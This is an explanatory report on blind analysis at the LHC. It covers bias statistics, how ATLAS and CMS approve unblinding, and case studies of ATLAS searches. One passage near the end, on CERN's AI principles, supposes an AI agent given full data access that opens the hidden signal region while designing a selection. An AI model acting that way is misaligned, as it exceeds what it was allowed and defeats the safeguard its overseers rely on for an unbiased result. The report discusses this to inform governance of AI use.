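# Approval before unblinding in the ATLAS and CMS collaborations, and whether it would work for AI agents

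## Why physicists hide the data that hold the answer

ATLAS and CMS are the two large general-purpose experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons. A collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists runs each experiment and shares its name. When a team in either collaboration looks for a new particle, it usually designs the whole analysis without seeing the data in which the particle would appear (blinding), and looks at those data only after colleagues have reviewed the work and agreed (unblinding). Physicists call this practice blind analysis. At least one framework for AI agents (language models that plan and carry out a task by running code) now copies it. Whether approval can serve the same purpose for agents depends on what it achieves in physics.

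### A search at the LHC

Protons collide at the centre of each detector about a billion times a second. The experiments can record up to 1,000 of those collisions a second (Junk and Lyons, 2020, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*), so an automatic system keeps the interesting ones and permanently discards the rest. Software then turns the detector's electronic signals from each recorded collision, called an event, into particle tracks and energies.

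A search team discards nearly all of the events. Gombas (2025), in *Search for a Heavy-philic W' Boson using Proton-Proton Collisions*, looked in ATLAS data for a hypothetical heavy particle that interacts only with the two heaviest quarks, the top and the bottom. The search kept events with one electron or muon and at least five jets (sprays of particles), at least three of them from bottom quarks. Each such requirement is a selection cut. Events from known processes that pass the cuts are background. The data Gombas used contain about 116 million collisions that made an ordinary pair of top quarks, and some of those leave much the same debris as the hypothetical particle would. No set of cuts removes them all, so the team checks whether more events survive than background alone would produce.

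That takes a prediction, most of which comes from simulation. Programs generate artificial collisions, follow the debris through a model of the detector and output the result in the same format as real data. Simulations have errors, so the team also compares them with real events in a control region, a part of the data where little or no signal is expected, such as events that fail one of the cuts. The signal region is where the process they are looking for would show up. In a blind search, the team may study the control region freely but may not look at the signal region until the analysis is fixed.

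### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose known processes are expected to produce 100 events in the signal region, and the new particle, if it exists as predicted, would add 20. Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics*, write the expected count as μs + b, where b is the background (here 100), s is the predicted signal (here 20) and μ is the signal strength. The team expects 100 events if there is no signal (μ = 0) and 120 if the signal is as strong as predicted (μ = 1). A count of 110 would give a measured μ of 0.5.

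Counts scatter by chance. The typical size of the scatter, called the standard deviation or σ, is about the square root of the expected count. If 100 events are expected, σ is about 10, and a count of 120 is a 2σ excess. The p-value is the probability of getting an excess at least that large if there is no signal. For a 2σ excess it is about 0.023, or one in 44. People often misread the p-value as the probability that there is no signal. By convention, particle physicists call a 3σ excess "evidence" and a 5σ excess, which has a p-value of about one in 3.5 million, a discovery.

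The predicted background of 100 is uncertain, and the fit accounts for this with nuisance parameters, which are quantities that nobody set out to measure but whose values affect the result. *The CMS statistical analysis and combination tool* (2024), which documents the software behind most CMS results, gives the example of an 11% uncertainty on the luminosity, which measures how much collision data the experiment took. Setting that parameter to +1 multiplies the expected rates by 1.11, and setting it to −1 divides them by 1.11. On a background of 100, this shift is about as large as the random scatter, so the fit measures μ less precisely.

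A team can test the fit on artificial data before it is allowed to look at the real data in the signal region. A toy dataset is drawn at random from the model, so one toy might contain 93 events and the next 108. Fitting thousands of toys shows how often the procedure goes wrong. In an Asimov dataset, every count equals its expected value, even if that is 103.7 events. A single fit to it gives the search's typical expected sensitivity. Cowan and his co-authors took the name from an Isaac Asimov story in which a single representative voter replaces the whole electorate.

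### How looking changes the result

A team that can see the signal region while it is still choosing its cuts can bias its result without being dishonest. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005), the standard review, points out that a search is often about equally sensitive over a wide range of values for a cut. Any value in that range is defensible. But the number of events in the signal region varies by chance from one value to the next, and someone who can see that number may unknowingly choose a cut that gives a number they like. The p-value computed afterwards doesn't account for this choice.

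Suppose a team has ten defensible versions of its event selection and the data contain no signal. For simplicity, assume the versions select entirely different events, so their fluctuations are independent. Each version has a 0.977 probability of staying below a 2σ excess, so the chance that at least one shows an excess of 2σ or more is 1 − 0.977^10, or about 21%. If the team reports that version with its face-value p-value of 0.023, it understates the chance of a fluke by a factor of nine.

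Real versions of a selection overlap, which brings the figure down. Raise an energy threshold slightly and most of the events stay in the sample, so the old count and the new one rise and fall together and the second look adds little fresh chance of a fluke. Ten versions that selected identical events would give 2.3% again, and real choices land somewhere between that and 21%. (Real teams also have far more than ten choices, which pushes the other way.)

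Picking the best of ten looks would hardly ever produce a 5σ excess. Klein and Roodman give a nastier example, in which small biases multiply. Start with 2,500 background events in the region of interest and apply ten cuts in a row, each of which truly keeps 90% of events. About 872 should survive. Now let the analyst tune each cut with an eye on that region, so that it keeps 1% more events there than it should. The apparent signal, in units of σ, is

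(1.01^10 − 1) × √(2500 × 0.9^10) ≈ 3.1,

or some 91 surplus events with no new particle behind them. Klein and Roodman concede that a full 1% on every cut would take either hard tuning or a lucky fluctuation to start from.

Bias can also enter through choices other than cuts. In a search for something very rare, a handful of events can decide the outcome, and almost any event looks odd if examined for long enough, so physicists can always find a reason to keep or drop it. Bias can also affect which corrections they make and when they stop work, often in favour of the expected answer. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes an experimenter who gets a result that disagrees with accepted theory, looks for bugs, finds some, and stops looking once the result agrees, leaving the remaining bugs in place.

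It is hard to establish how much of this has happened. Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s agree with one another but differ by 17 km/s from the later, far more precise value. Klein and Roodman also examined the published histories of four particle properties and found that new measurements clustered more tightly around the average accepted at the time than around the modern one. They call the evidence circumstantial, since teams that share a technique also share its errors. Junk and Lyons recount the case of a claimed particle, the pentaquark Θ⁺. Four experiments reported evidence for it in 2003, at 4 to 5σ, and six more followed, but later studies with much more data found nothing. They offer non-blind event selection as one of several explanations.

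In 1981 a Stanford group that levitated niobium spheres reported fractional electric charges, a possible sign of free quarks, in 14 of 39 measurements. The group had decided which runs to accept and which corrections to apply while looking at the charges. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a random number to each charge and that the group subtract it only after making those decisions. The experiment published no further results.

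### The case for blinding, and what it costs

Physicists handle most sources of bias by estimating their size and widening the stated uncertainty to match. Klein and Roodman's central argument is that nobody can estimate the bias that comes from an experimenter's own preferences, so it has to be prevented. They add that experiments have become too expensive to repeat quickly, so a wrong result may stand for years. In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel-winning physicist Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blinding. The distorting motives they listed, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, include wanting to beat a competitor and not wanting to publish an odd number. They expected blinding to make researchers think harder about how they might be wrong, but they left its effectiveness as a question for future research.

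The form of blinding depends on the measurement. Searches usually use a hidden signal box, which experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory introduced around 1990 to search for a forbidden kaon decay. The team tuned its cuts on events outside the box, then opened it and found it empty. For a precise measurement of one number, a program can keep the answer shifted by a secret offset until the work is complete. *Alcock-Paczynski Blinding Scheme for the Ly-α Forest Analysis* (2026) proposes altering cosmological survey data near the start of processing, because hiding only the final parameters gives weaker protection while the team is still developing the earlier steps.

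The most serious objection to blinding is that researchers who aren't allowed to look at their data can miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was searching for a rare pion decay. He concentrated on suppressing background because an earlier experiment had put the decay's rate below one in a million. Then he heard that a team at CERN had seen it at about one in ten thousand. The signal was in his own data and "could have been seen on the first day". Opening a small sample of the data early would have revealed the signal, and several experiments do this.

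Blinding also has more routine drawbacks. Some cross-checks have to wait until after unblinding. A team that hides all its real data can't use any for calibration, so LHC teams leave control regions open. The team also has to know where to put the hidden box, and Klein and Roodman thought the technique ill-suited to new particles of unknown mass. The Higgs boson search could still use it, according to *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (2021), because earlier exclusions had narrowed down the mass. Blinding also doesn't correct a miscalibrated detector or a bad simulation. If the opened box is full of a background that the team forgot to cut, Klein and Roodman see no virtue in publishing a result known to be wrong. They would let the team add the cut, provided the paper reports that it was added after unblinding.

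Recent LHC results show no sign of widespread tuning towards discoveries. When a search finds nothing, physicists publish a limit, which is the largest signal the data still allow. Beside it they publish the limit they expected, with bands showing how far chance should move the observed one. Sahin and Özcan (2026), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, checked 55 ATLAS and CMS publications from 2020 to 2025. Under the usual reading of the bands, 95.4% of observed limits should fall inside the 2σ band. For CMS 95.3% did, and for ATLAS 99.2% did. The ATLAS figure is higher than it should be, but cautious uncertainty estimates, small event counts, or expected limits computed after a fit to the data could explain it. These results don't show that blinding prevented tuning, because there is no comparison group of unblinded searches and the sample covers only exclusion limits.

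### Deciding when to look

The analysts must eventually look at the hidden data to get a result, and unblinding can't be undone. If they find a mistake afterward, they have to fix it knowing the answer, and they may again be tempted to let the answer influence their choices. So the signal region should stay hidden until the analysis is finished, and somebody has to judge when it is finished. The analysts know the work best, but they are also the most eager to see the answer.

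One solution is to write the condition for unblinding as a list of tests. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2026), an analysis of how matter bends the light of distant galaxies, used two. The real data had to resemble the simulated universes on which the team had trained its neural networks, and the networks had to give stable answers that agreed with one another. For the second test, the team shifted every answer to the same dummy value so that it could check the agreement without seeing the result. The team unblinded the result after both tests passed.

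Large particle physics collaborations have mostly let people decide when to unblind. Klein and Roodman recommend that a wider group than the analysts approve unblinding, as part of the internal review that every paper already goes through. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) describes how this worked at BABAR, a collaboration at Stanford. The analysts presented their work while the answer was still hidden, made the changes that reviewers asked for, and unblinded once a wider group or a review committee was satisfied. Because the reviewers were blind too, they couldn't ask for more checks just because they disliked the result.

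CMS's explanation for the public also says that the wider collaboration signs off before the signal region is opened. *Experimental HEP Analyses*, a set of ATLAS training slides, likewise makes permission to unblind part of the approval procedure, and tells newcomers not to change the strategy afterwards without a strong reason, such as a bug. Until permission is given, members refrain from looking largely by choice. They share the recorded data, and one group's control region is sometimes another group's signal region. Junk and Lyons write that the process relies on members' good faith not to look.

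## Who approves unblinding in ATLAS and CMS

Most of the detailed rules on unblinding in ATLAS and CMS are on web pages that only members can open, so outsiders have to piece the procedure together from general descriptions, training slides and a few presentations in which teams asked for permission to unblind.

A year before the LHC started, ATLAS members were still debating whether blind analysis was feasible there, according to *Challenges for early discovery in ATLAS and CMS* (2007). The conference paper also predicts strong pressure for early results and strong competition between and within the two experiments.

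### From proposal to paper in CMS

CMS described its approval process in a 2011 newsletter article and keeps a shortened version on its website. A team presents a proposal to the conveners, the physicists who lead a working group such as the one for the Higgs boson or the top quark, and they decide whether the analysis goes ahead. Usually a subgroup hears the proposal before the conveners do and follows the work up to the first big review, as Olsen and Malgeri explained to newcomers in *PC Induction* (2014).

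An accepted topic goes into the CMS Analysis Database, which members reach through an interface called CADI. Any member can look up who is working on what and join in, so a search is visible throughout CMS even years before it has a result.

The team records its work in analysis notes, long internal documents detailed enough for colleagues to check the work. SPRACE's *CMS Physics Analysis*, a guide by a Brazilian member institute, describes up-to-date notes as essential for every later step. When the conveners are satisfied with progress, they schedule the pre-approval, a meeting at which one of the authors presents the analysis to other CMS members. The whole collaboration must have access to the material at least a week before the meeting. Discussions can get very heated, which CMS suggests is because everyone expects the papers they sign to be watertight.

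The working group oversees the analysis until pre-approval, after which the Analysis Review Committee (ARC) takes charge. An ARC typically has three members. The Physics Coordinator, who steers the approval of physics results, and the chair of the Publications Committee appoint them jointly. Senior members often suggest names.

Once the authors have dealt with the questions from the meeting and from the ARC, they give an approval talk. CMS announces the talk two weeks ahead and freezes the documentation on the day of the announcement, so that members can read a fixed version and raise objections early. After the talk, the ARC recommends either approval or more work. If CMS wants to show an approved result at a conference before the paper is ready, it can release a Physics Analysis Summary.

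The paper also goes through a collaboration-wide review, in which everyone who will sign it can comment on the wording and the physics. This review sometimes overlaps with the approval of the analysis. The authors, the ARC and others then go through the whole paper together in a Final Reading before it goes to a journal.

Neither the newsletter article nor the SPRACE guide mentions unblinding. CMS's public explanation, *Blinding and unblinding analyses* (2012, since updated), puts the wider collaboration's sign-off before unblinding but doesn't name the meeting where it happens. The meeting is unlikely to be the approval talk, because a public summary can follow immediately and the team needs its result by then. The sign-off more likely happens at pre-approval or in a later agreement with the ARC. Conveners can also hold a team back earlier. In one CMS photon measurement, a message from them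 kept the still-blinded analysis from going to pre-approval.

According to the CMS public page, at least two independent teams usually carry out the steps of an analysis as a cross-check, and the sign-off follows if the teams see similar results in the background region. After unblinding, the collaboration examines the results again before making them public.

This seems to conflict with *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, in which Chekanov, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, says that several independent groups rarely perform the same analysis with different methods. Both accounts may be right if the second CMS team usually repeats the first team's method. Two teams that write separate code for the same selection will catch each other's programming errors, but probably not a bad assumption about the background that both took from the same plan.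 CMS gives no figures for how often a second team exists or how independently it works.

### From proposal to paper in ATLAS

In ATLAS, two analysis contacts direct a team's work until publication. The subgroup's conveners rank above them, followed by two conveners for the whole physics group and then the Physics Coordinators, who make the high-level decisions, including those on analysis approval. All of these posts except the contacts' have two-year terms, according to the ATLAS training slides *Experimental HEP Analyses*. The team documents its work in an internal note with enough detail, including filenames and software versions, for a colleague to repeat it. Reviewers work mainly from that note.

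ATLAS tracks its analyses in a web system called Glance, where every member, analysis and public result has an entry. *ATLAS Analysis Papers and Conference Notes* (Frias, 2012) describes 17 steps in three phases for a paper, and ten steps for a conference note, which presents results early. Glance has a rule for who may approve each step, and once that person approves it, the system emails whoever has to act next. By April 2012 Glance contained 275 papers and 371 conference notes.

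ATLAS has since added a formal opening phase, called Phase 0, according to *A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020). In this phase, ATLAS forms the analysis team, identifies the conveners who will oversee it and approves the main physics goals. A group convener then requests an Editorial Board, and the chair of the Publication Committee appoints its members. This small committee enforces ATLAS policies, reviews the analysis, its documentation and its paper, and decides whether the work is worth publishing in the proposed form.

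In Phase 1, the draft paper circulates to the whole collaboration, and the comments are discussed at a paper approval meeting. In Phase 2, the draft circulates again, and the text is closed to further editing at another meeting. The paper is signed off by the Publication Committee chair and the Spokesperson, who leads ATLAS and has final responsibility for the quality of its results.

Neither written account of the workflow mentions unblinding. Both mainly describe software for producing papers, and a team can unblind well before it has a paper to circulate. One has to look at individual analyses to see the unblinding step.

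### Two teams ask to unblind

Fairly complete records from 2023 exist for two ATLAS searches, each presented by a member of the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing. *HH → γγ+ML Unblinding approval request closure* (Sha, 2023) describes a search for pairs of Higgs bosons in which one boson decays to two photons and the other produces electrons, muons or taus. The team hid events with a two-photon mass between 120 and 130 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of mass in particle physics), because the Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV. It could use the events on either side, called sidebands, to measure the background.

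The team circulated its supporting note on 9 December 2022, met its Editorial Board twice and took its request to a separate "unblinding approval" meeting. The team received ten tasks, then more at a meeting on 31 January. Sha presented the answers to the later tasks on 10 March.

Much of the list was about documentation. Reviewers wanted replies to every comment, clearer labels on plots and an explanation of how the team had chosen the boundaries between its event categories. One reviewer asked for a slide explaining the fit because so many people had misunderstood it.

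One reviewer request made the search less sensitive. The team had used a machine-learning classifier to sort one class of events into three regions, and the two most signal-like regions contained a total of only four sideband events. Reviewers asked for larger regions. The team merged all three, which raised the expected upper limit from that class of events from 25.16 to 37.07. The expected limit for the whole search rose from 14.87 to 17.75, or about 19%. A reviewer then asked whether the team had tried merging only the top two regions. Sha answered that it hadn't, "to avoid the same argument as before".

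The team had not yet looked at the data in the hidden band, so it could make a change that large without any suspicion that it had picked the version that gave the better result.

Reviewers also wanted the team to compare its background curve with a curve fitted directly to the sidebands of each category. The stated uncertainty covered the difference in five of the seven categories and, Sha reported, "almost" covered it in the other two. Sha cites no threshold for an acceptable shortfall, so presumably the reviewers had to decide whether "almost" was good enough.

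The other search looked for a new heavy particle that decays to a Higgs boson and a second new particle. On 30 January, Zhang (2023) listed the team's tasks in *X → SH → γγ + leptons Unblinding Approval Request Closure*. Some of the search's regions contained a single event, too few for the approximate formulas that physicists normally use to calculate limits. Reviewers told the team to run toy datasets in those regions or to merge regions. The Editorial Board also wanted the appendix on the statistical analysis finished before unblinding.

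Approval took until June. The team had first results within about a week, and Zhang presented them in *First Look on X → SH → γγ + leptons Unblinding Results* (2023). The team tested 20 mass combinations for the two new particles. The observed limit fell within the 2σ band around the expected limit for all 20, and within the 1σ band for 19. Zhang called the results reasonable and planned to add them to the draft that week.

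After unblinding, the team still needed approval for its results, which it took to a meeting of its physics group, covering Higgs and diboson searches, on 25 August. By then it had drafted a paper and answered the comments received up to 21 August, according to Zhang's slides for that meeting, *X → SH → γγ + leptons Unblinding Results* (2023). So there were at least two decisions, one to unblind the data and another on the results. The same three people sat on the Editorial Board in June and August, but by August they could see the limits.

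Neither Sha nor Zhang names the person or committee that gives final approval to unblind. The Editorial Board has some influence, since it could insist on a finished appendix. The Physics Coordinators decide on analysis approval in general, but it is unclear from the public documents whether one of them approves each unblinding.

Practice also varies within ATLAS. *AIs for the HBSM pre-approval* (Fadol, 2022) lists action items ("AIs") "required for unblinding" after a pre-approval meeting. The teams of Sha and Zhang instead made a separate unblinding request. Three analyses are too few to tell whether the groups follow different rules or only use different names.

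Some LHC searches have no hidden region. A search for a new particle that decays to two jets looks for a bump on a smoothly falling background. In Chekanov's account, physicists understand that background to a few percent, while the searches look for bumps of less than a few parts in a thousand, so no prediction made in advance is precise enough. Analysts in such searches can take the standard selections from other ATLAS or CMS groups, promise not to alter them, and look at the data directly. Most of the checking then happens after they have seen the result.

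### How independent the reviewers are

Every reviewer in these procedures belongs to the collaboration, and nearly every member is listed as an author on its papers. In CMS, members are listed from a year after they join until a year after they leave. A member of an ARC or an Editorial Board is therefore normally an author of the paper under review.

A collaboration's reviewers sign the papers they review, so they have more to lose than a journal's referee if a bad paper gets through. But they also share the credit for a discovery and have an interest in publishing before the rival experiment does.

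The main safeguard is that the analysts don't choose their own reviewers. In CMS, the two people who appoint the ARC come from outside the working group overseeing the analysis. ATLAS seems to have moved in the same direction. In the procedure Frias described in 2012, the physics group leader helped form the Editorial Board, together with the Publication Committee chair and the Spokesperson. By 2020, the convener only requested a board, and the Publication Committee chair appointed it.

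Reviewers appointed from further away know less about the subject. According to Junk and Lyons, CDF, an older collider experiment near Chicago, settled on collaborators who had worked on similar topics but were not directly involved in the result. The two ATLAS boards from 2023 look similar. Sha's reviewers came from institutes in Annecy, Bucharest and California, and Zhang's from Illinois, Taipei and Seattle.

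People from different institutes may still have close ties, since they may have worked together for years in the same physics group. Conveners change every two years, so someone who asks for permission now may soon be the one who grants it. Reviewers also become involved in the analysis. An Editorial Board is supposed to help improve the paper as well as judge it, and after months of requests, some of the choices in the analysis are the reviewers' own.

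The sociologists Merz and Sorgner (2022), in *Organizational complexity in big science*, interviewed 30 ATLAS members, from doctoral students to a deputy spokesperson, about how the collaboration runs itself. The interviewees described more formal rules and more committees than in earlier experiments. They tended to find the many approval steps cumbersome but thought they kept order. Merz and Sorgner see the committees as a way to keep a very large collaboration participatory, because members serve for fixed periods and the posts are open to everyone. The study didn't cover blinding, and its interviews can't show how often a reviewer refuses permission. No public count of refusals seems to exist for either collaboration.

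### What stops an analyst from looking early

Few technical barriers stop a team from looking at its signal region before approval. At the LHC, one team usually handles many stages of the data processing, including the reconstruction of its own signal region. A small team with easy access to the data can therefore look at the region, "intentionally or unintentionally", as Chekanov puts it. In Sha's search, the team could study an event at 119 GeV but not one at 121 GeV. Excluding the second event takes one line in the team's own code, which someone can leave out by accident.

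Chekanov thinks blinding works best when one group holds the data and another designs the analysis. A technical team would hide the signal region and give the analysts only the remaining data.

STAR, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, did something close to this when it compared collisions of two kinds of atomic nuclei. Analysts had no access to information identifying the nuclei until the collaboration agreed to unblind, according to *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019). A committee followed each analysis from early on. When it was satisfied, the analysts presented their work to the conveners and the physics analysis coordinator. After unblinding, reviewers verified that the team had produced its results with the frozen code. Because good calibration can require unblinded data, management decided case by case how far to blind the people who did it.

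STAR had to hide only one piece of information and could remove it from the data before distributing them. ATLAS and CMS run hundreds of analyses on shared data, and each analysis hides a different region, so STAR's method would require preparing separate data for every team.

Araque Espinosa and colleagues describe how ATLAS restricts access to its documents, but they describe no such restriction on the events in a signal region. Only authorised members can open an analysis team's document repository, and only people with a particular role can add changes to the branch from which the Physics Office submits a paper.

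Neither collaboration seems to have published a penalty for looking at the hidden data early. Their visible power is over publication. A paper needs the collaboration's approval, and CMS members may present only approved material at conferences, according to SPRACE. If a team admitted to looking early, or its reviewers found a plot that included hidden events, the collaboration could demand changes or hold the paper back. If an analyst looked alone and kept quiet, it's hard to see how anyone would find out, because the reviewers would see a sensible set of cuts with a good reason for each, just as they would from an analyst who hadn't looked.

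None of this means that early looks are common. Merz and Sorgner found that ATLAS members sometimes get around formal rules, but their example is the selection of conference speakers. Other parts of the procedure also make an early look less useful. ATLAS has groups that test standard software for identifying particles, and analysis teams are expected to use it. One doctoral student told the sociologists that a new algorithm gave results almost twice as good as the standard tool's but met resistance because it was more complicated. That frustrated the student, but analysts have fewer choices to tune when the collaboration makes some of them centrally. Having to justify each remaining choice in a long internal note should help too.

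Readers of the finished paper know even less about the blinding than the reviewers do. Chekanov complains that published articles often don't explain how strictly the team blinded itself, and he recommends that every paper state the kind of blinding used. Other fields have the same problem. *Direct detection of dark matter* (2023), a critical review of dark matter searches, notes that collaborations usually unblind in private, so outsiders can rely only on their colleagues' honesty and professionalism.

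### Rules on AI in analyses

Neither ATLAS nor CMS appears to have published its own rules on AI agents in physics analyses. The closest guidance is CERN's general principles for the use of AI, issued in November 2025. They apply to CERN, its personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities, and they explicitly cover data analysis.

Users must document when and how they use AI and what it contributes to a decision. Humans keep ultimate responsibility. AI must "always remain under human control", and a human must consistently and critically assess and validate its outputs.

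The principles don't mention blinded data or specify when the human check has to happen. Suppose a physicist gives an agent access to a full dataset, and the agent designs a selection, opens the signal region and writes up the result. If the physicist then checks everything carefully, a human has validated the output, but the analysis has still lost the protection of blinding because the agent could see the answer while making choices. The collaboration's ordinary rule against unblinding without permission would presumably forbid this, since the physicist is responsible for what the agent does. But that rule relies on a person's promise not to look, and the principles don't specify who makes that promise when an agent handles the data.

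CERN's AI steering group has planned a new CERN policy on AI usage. But CERN's AI strategy for 2026–2030 is about CERN as an institution and refers to the experiments' own AI work separately, so rules for an ATLAS or CMS analysis would probably have to come from the collaborations themselves.

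## An ATLAS four-lepton search: what reviewers required before unblinding

Public records of one ATLAS search, mostly slides on the website of the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, cover the process from the unblinding request to the published paper. The team gave its pre-approval talk on 27 October 2022. Reviewers responded with six items "required for unblinding" and five further questions, and Fadol presented the answers on 10 November. The team unblinded its data about three months later, after it had fixed one error and the conveners had let it postpone one of the six items.

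### The search

Protons collide head-on, so the sideways momentum of everything that comes out should add up to zero. If the sideways momentum of the visible particles doesn't, something left the detector unseen. Physicists call this imbalance missing transverse momentum. Neutrinos cause it, and dark matter would too.

The team looked for two chains of decays. In one, a heavy particle R decays to a particle H and a particle S, which escapes unseen. In the other, a heavy particle A decays to H and a Z boson, which can produce leptons, jets or neutrinos. In both, H decays to two Z bosons. The team kept events with four leptons, which here means electrons or muons. If all four come from H, their combined mass equals the mass of H, so such events would form a narrow peak in the distribution of four-lepton masses.

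Ordinary pairs of Z bosons make up about 96% of the background, according to the published paper, *Search for heavy resonances in final states with four leptons* (2024). The number of these events falls smoothly as the four-lepton mass increases. The team searched above 200 GeV in seven signal regions, which differ in the number of jets and the amount of missing momentum. The control region covered 80 to 170 GeV.

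### Pulls and rankings

The first item on the list was a set of pull and ranking plots, which show how the nuisance parameters behave in the fit.

Each nuisance parameter starts with a value and an uncertainty from a separate calibration or calculation. The fit may then change the value, and the parameter's pull is that change divided by the starting uncertainty. A pull plot shows the pull of every parameter, with a bar for the uncertainty that remains after the fit. Suppose a calibration determines electron energies to within 1%, and the fit gives that parameter a pull of +2. Either the calibration is off by 2%, or something else is wrong with the simulation and the fit has shifted the electron energies to compensate. A very short bar is also suspicious, because it would mean that the fit had measured the electron energy better from a handful of four-lepton events than the dedicated calibration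 did.

A ranking plot sorts the parameters of a fit by how much each one affects the measured signal. The program fixes one parameter a unit above its fitted value, repeats the fit and records how much the signal changes. It then does the same a unit below, and repeats both steps for every other parameter. If a supposedly minor effect ranks first, someone may have entered it twice or with the wrong size.

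Fadol's November plots covered only experimental uncertainties, such as how efficiently the detector identifies muons. Luminosity ranked first in both regions shown, but other uncertainties mattered more in the end. In September, Fadol had shown the Editorial Board rankings for four mass combinations (*Search for heavy resonances decaying to 4ℓ and missing transverse energy*, 2022). The uncertainty in the mix of quarks and gluons that start the jets ranked first in all four, and it stayed near the top in the published paper. But at two of the six mass combinations that the paper ranks, the largest uncertainty concerns how the simulation adds extra radiation to Z pairs made by gluons. The team added that uncertainty to its internal note only in January, so the November plots could not have shown it.

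### The plots labelled "Observed"

Fadol showed two versions of each pull and ranking plot, one labelled "Observed" and one made from Asimov data. Asimov data match the model exactly, so when the fit uses the settings that generated them, every pull is zero and the plot shows only how tightly the fit constrains each parameter. Nonzero pulls require real data, which is what "Observed" normally means.

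The "Observed" plots cover two ranges of four-lepton mass. One is the control region, which the team was free to use. The other is everything above 200 GeV, and all seven signal regions lie in that range. On a plain reading, then, the team fitted real data from the mass range of the search before it had permission to unblind, and did so because reviewers asked. (The written request names missing transverse momentum above 200 GeV, not four-lepton mass. The slides don't explain the difference.)

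The plots show pulls and rankings for experimental uncertainties, from fits in which the team held the signal parameter at one. They don't show event counts, a mass distribution or a measured signal, so nobody could tell from them whether the data had a peak.

The slides don't specify which data counted as hidden or whether the fit used every event above 200 GeV. The draft of *Search for heavy resonances in final states with 4ℓ* (Fadol, Fang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier ATLAS paper that searched the same 2015–2018 data for heavy particles that decay to two Z bosons, so other ATLAS members had already studied four-lepton events at high mass. The new step in this search was to divide those events by jets and missing momentum, and the "Observed" plots show no sign of that division.

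### The cutflow, and the error in it

A cutflow is a table of how many events remain after each successive selection cut. Reviewers wanted one for the simulated signal, starting from the raw number of events generated.

The raw number matters because the limit depends on the fraction of signal events that survive. Suppose the team generated 150,000 events but a failed computing job lost half the files. If the team still divides the survivors by 150,000, the search appears to select half as many signal events as it really does, and every limit comes out a factor of two too weak. If the cutflow begins at 75,000, reviewers can see the mistake in its first row. In later rows, a cut that removes 60% of the signal when it should remove 5% probably has a wrong threshold or unit.

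In this search, the item revealed a problem. On 16 January 2023, more than two months after the answers to reviewers, Fadol (2023) reported in *Weekly update* that the team had fixed a "sequential problem" in the cutflow with a colleague's help and had corrected the note. This was supposed to be the last thing missing before unblinding.

The slides give no further detail about the problem, so it could have been in the table alone or in the selection itself. Its effect on the search was probably small. For particle A, the expected limits ran from 0.028 to 0.293 in September and from 0.028 to 0.289 after the fix. For R, the top of the range rose about 6%, from 0.305 to 0.322, which the uncertainties added in January could explain.

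### Injecting a signal

In the signal injection tests, the team added a known amount of signal to artificial data and ran the fit to check whether it responded correctly. Fadol reported the 95% upper limit for six pairs of masses. Each pair lists the mass of A or R first and the mass of H second.

| Decay and masses (GeV) | No signal | 1 injected | 2 injected | 10 injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
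| A → ZH (320, 220) | 0.284 | 1.333 | 2.415 | 11.029 |
| A → ZH (500, 400) | 0.173 | 1.261 | 2.318 | 10.728 |
| A → ZH (2090, 1000) | 0.036 | 1.178 | 2.270 | 10.030 |
| R → SH (390, 220) | 0.305 | 1.422 | 2.537 | 11.017 |
| R → SH (500, 300) | 0.135 | 1.289 | 2.401 | 11.090 |
| R → SH (1340, 250) | 0.090 | 1.253 | 2.341 | 10.896 |

The table in the slides has no units, but the September slides give the same expected limit for masses of 320 and 220 GeV as 0.284 femtobarns (fb). They also describe injecting a signal by setting the fitted parameter to one. That parameter is the production rate of A multiplied by the fraction that decays in the way the team was looking for, so an injected signal of 1 means a fixed rate of 1 fb, not μ = 1 in the sense of matching a theory's prediction. The dataset amounts to 139 inverse femtobarns, so 1 fb corresponds to 139 such decays, of which the detector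 and the cuts keep only some.

When the data contain no signal, the fit can rule out a signal above 0.284 fb. When they contain 1 fb of signal, a correct limit has to be above 1 fb, and the fit gives 1.333 fb. For larger signals, the limit rises to 2.415 fb and then 11.029 fb. The margin above the true value grows from 0.333 fb to 1.029 fb because a larger signal has a larger random scatter, and because some uncertainties, such as luminosity, are a percentage of the signal.

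The test could have failed in several ways, and the most dangerous is a limit that hardly moves when signal is injected. If the team injects 2 fb and the limit comes out at 0.5 fb, the fit has absorbed the peak into the background, and the paper would rule out a particle that exists. A limit of 5 fb for the same injection would suggest that the fit was counting background as signal or had lost most of its sensitivity. The test might also work at some masses and fail at others, because the team had simulated only about 70 mass combinations for each decay chain and interpolated between them to cover thousands. A bug in the interpolation could easily affect just part of the range.

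One entry in the table looks wrong. For masses of 2090 and 1000 GeV, the limit with 10 fb injected is 10.030 fb, a margin of only 0.030 fb. The margin with 2 fb injected at the same masses is 0.270 fb, and it should grow as the injected signal does. With 10 fb injected, even a perfect detector with no background would record 1,390 decays, give or take 37, and that scatter alone should put the limit about 0.44 fb above the injected value. The other five margins in that column are between 0.73 and 1.09 fb. The slides contain no comment on the entry, and the cause could be anything from a typing error to a fit that reached the edge of its allowed range. It can't have affected the published limits directly, because the paper only covers A masses up to 1,300 GeV. Still, a reviewer who compared the columns would have had good reason to ask about it.

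The test also can't show whether the team's background model is right. In September the team injected signals into Asimov data built from that model, and it presumably did the same in November, so the test can only show that the fit works when the model is right. The fitted amount of signal would also have been more informative than the limit, since a limit of 11.029 could come from a fit that found 10 fb or from one that found 9.5 fb with a larger uncertainty.

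### Preservation and written comments

Reviewers also asked for a plan to make the analysis reusable through RECAST, a system that stores an analysis so physicists can later run a different theory's predictions through the same cuts. To store an analysis, the team has to make it run without the person who wrote it. That can expose a step done by hand or a file that exists only in one student's directory, though it has little to do with bias.

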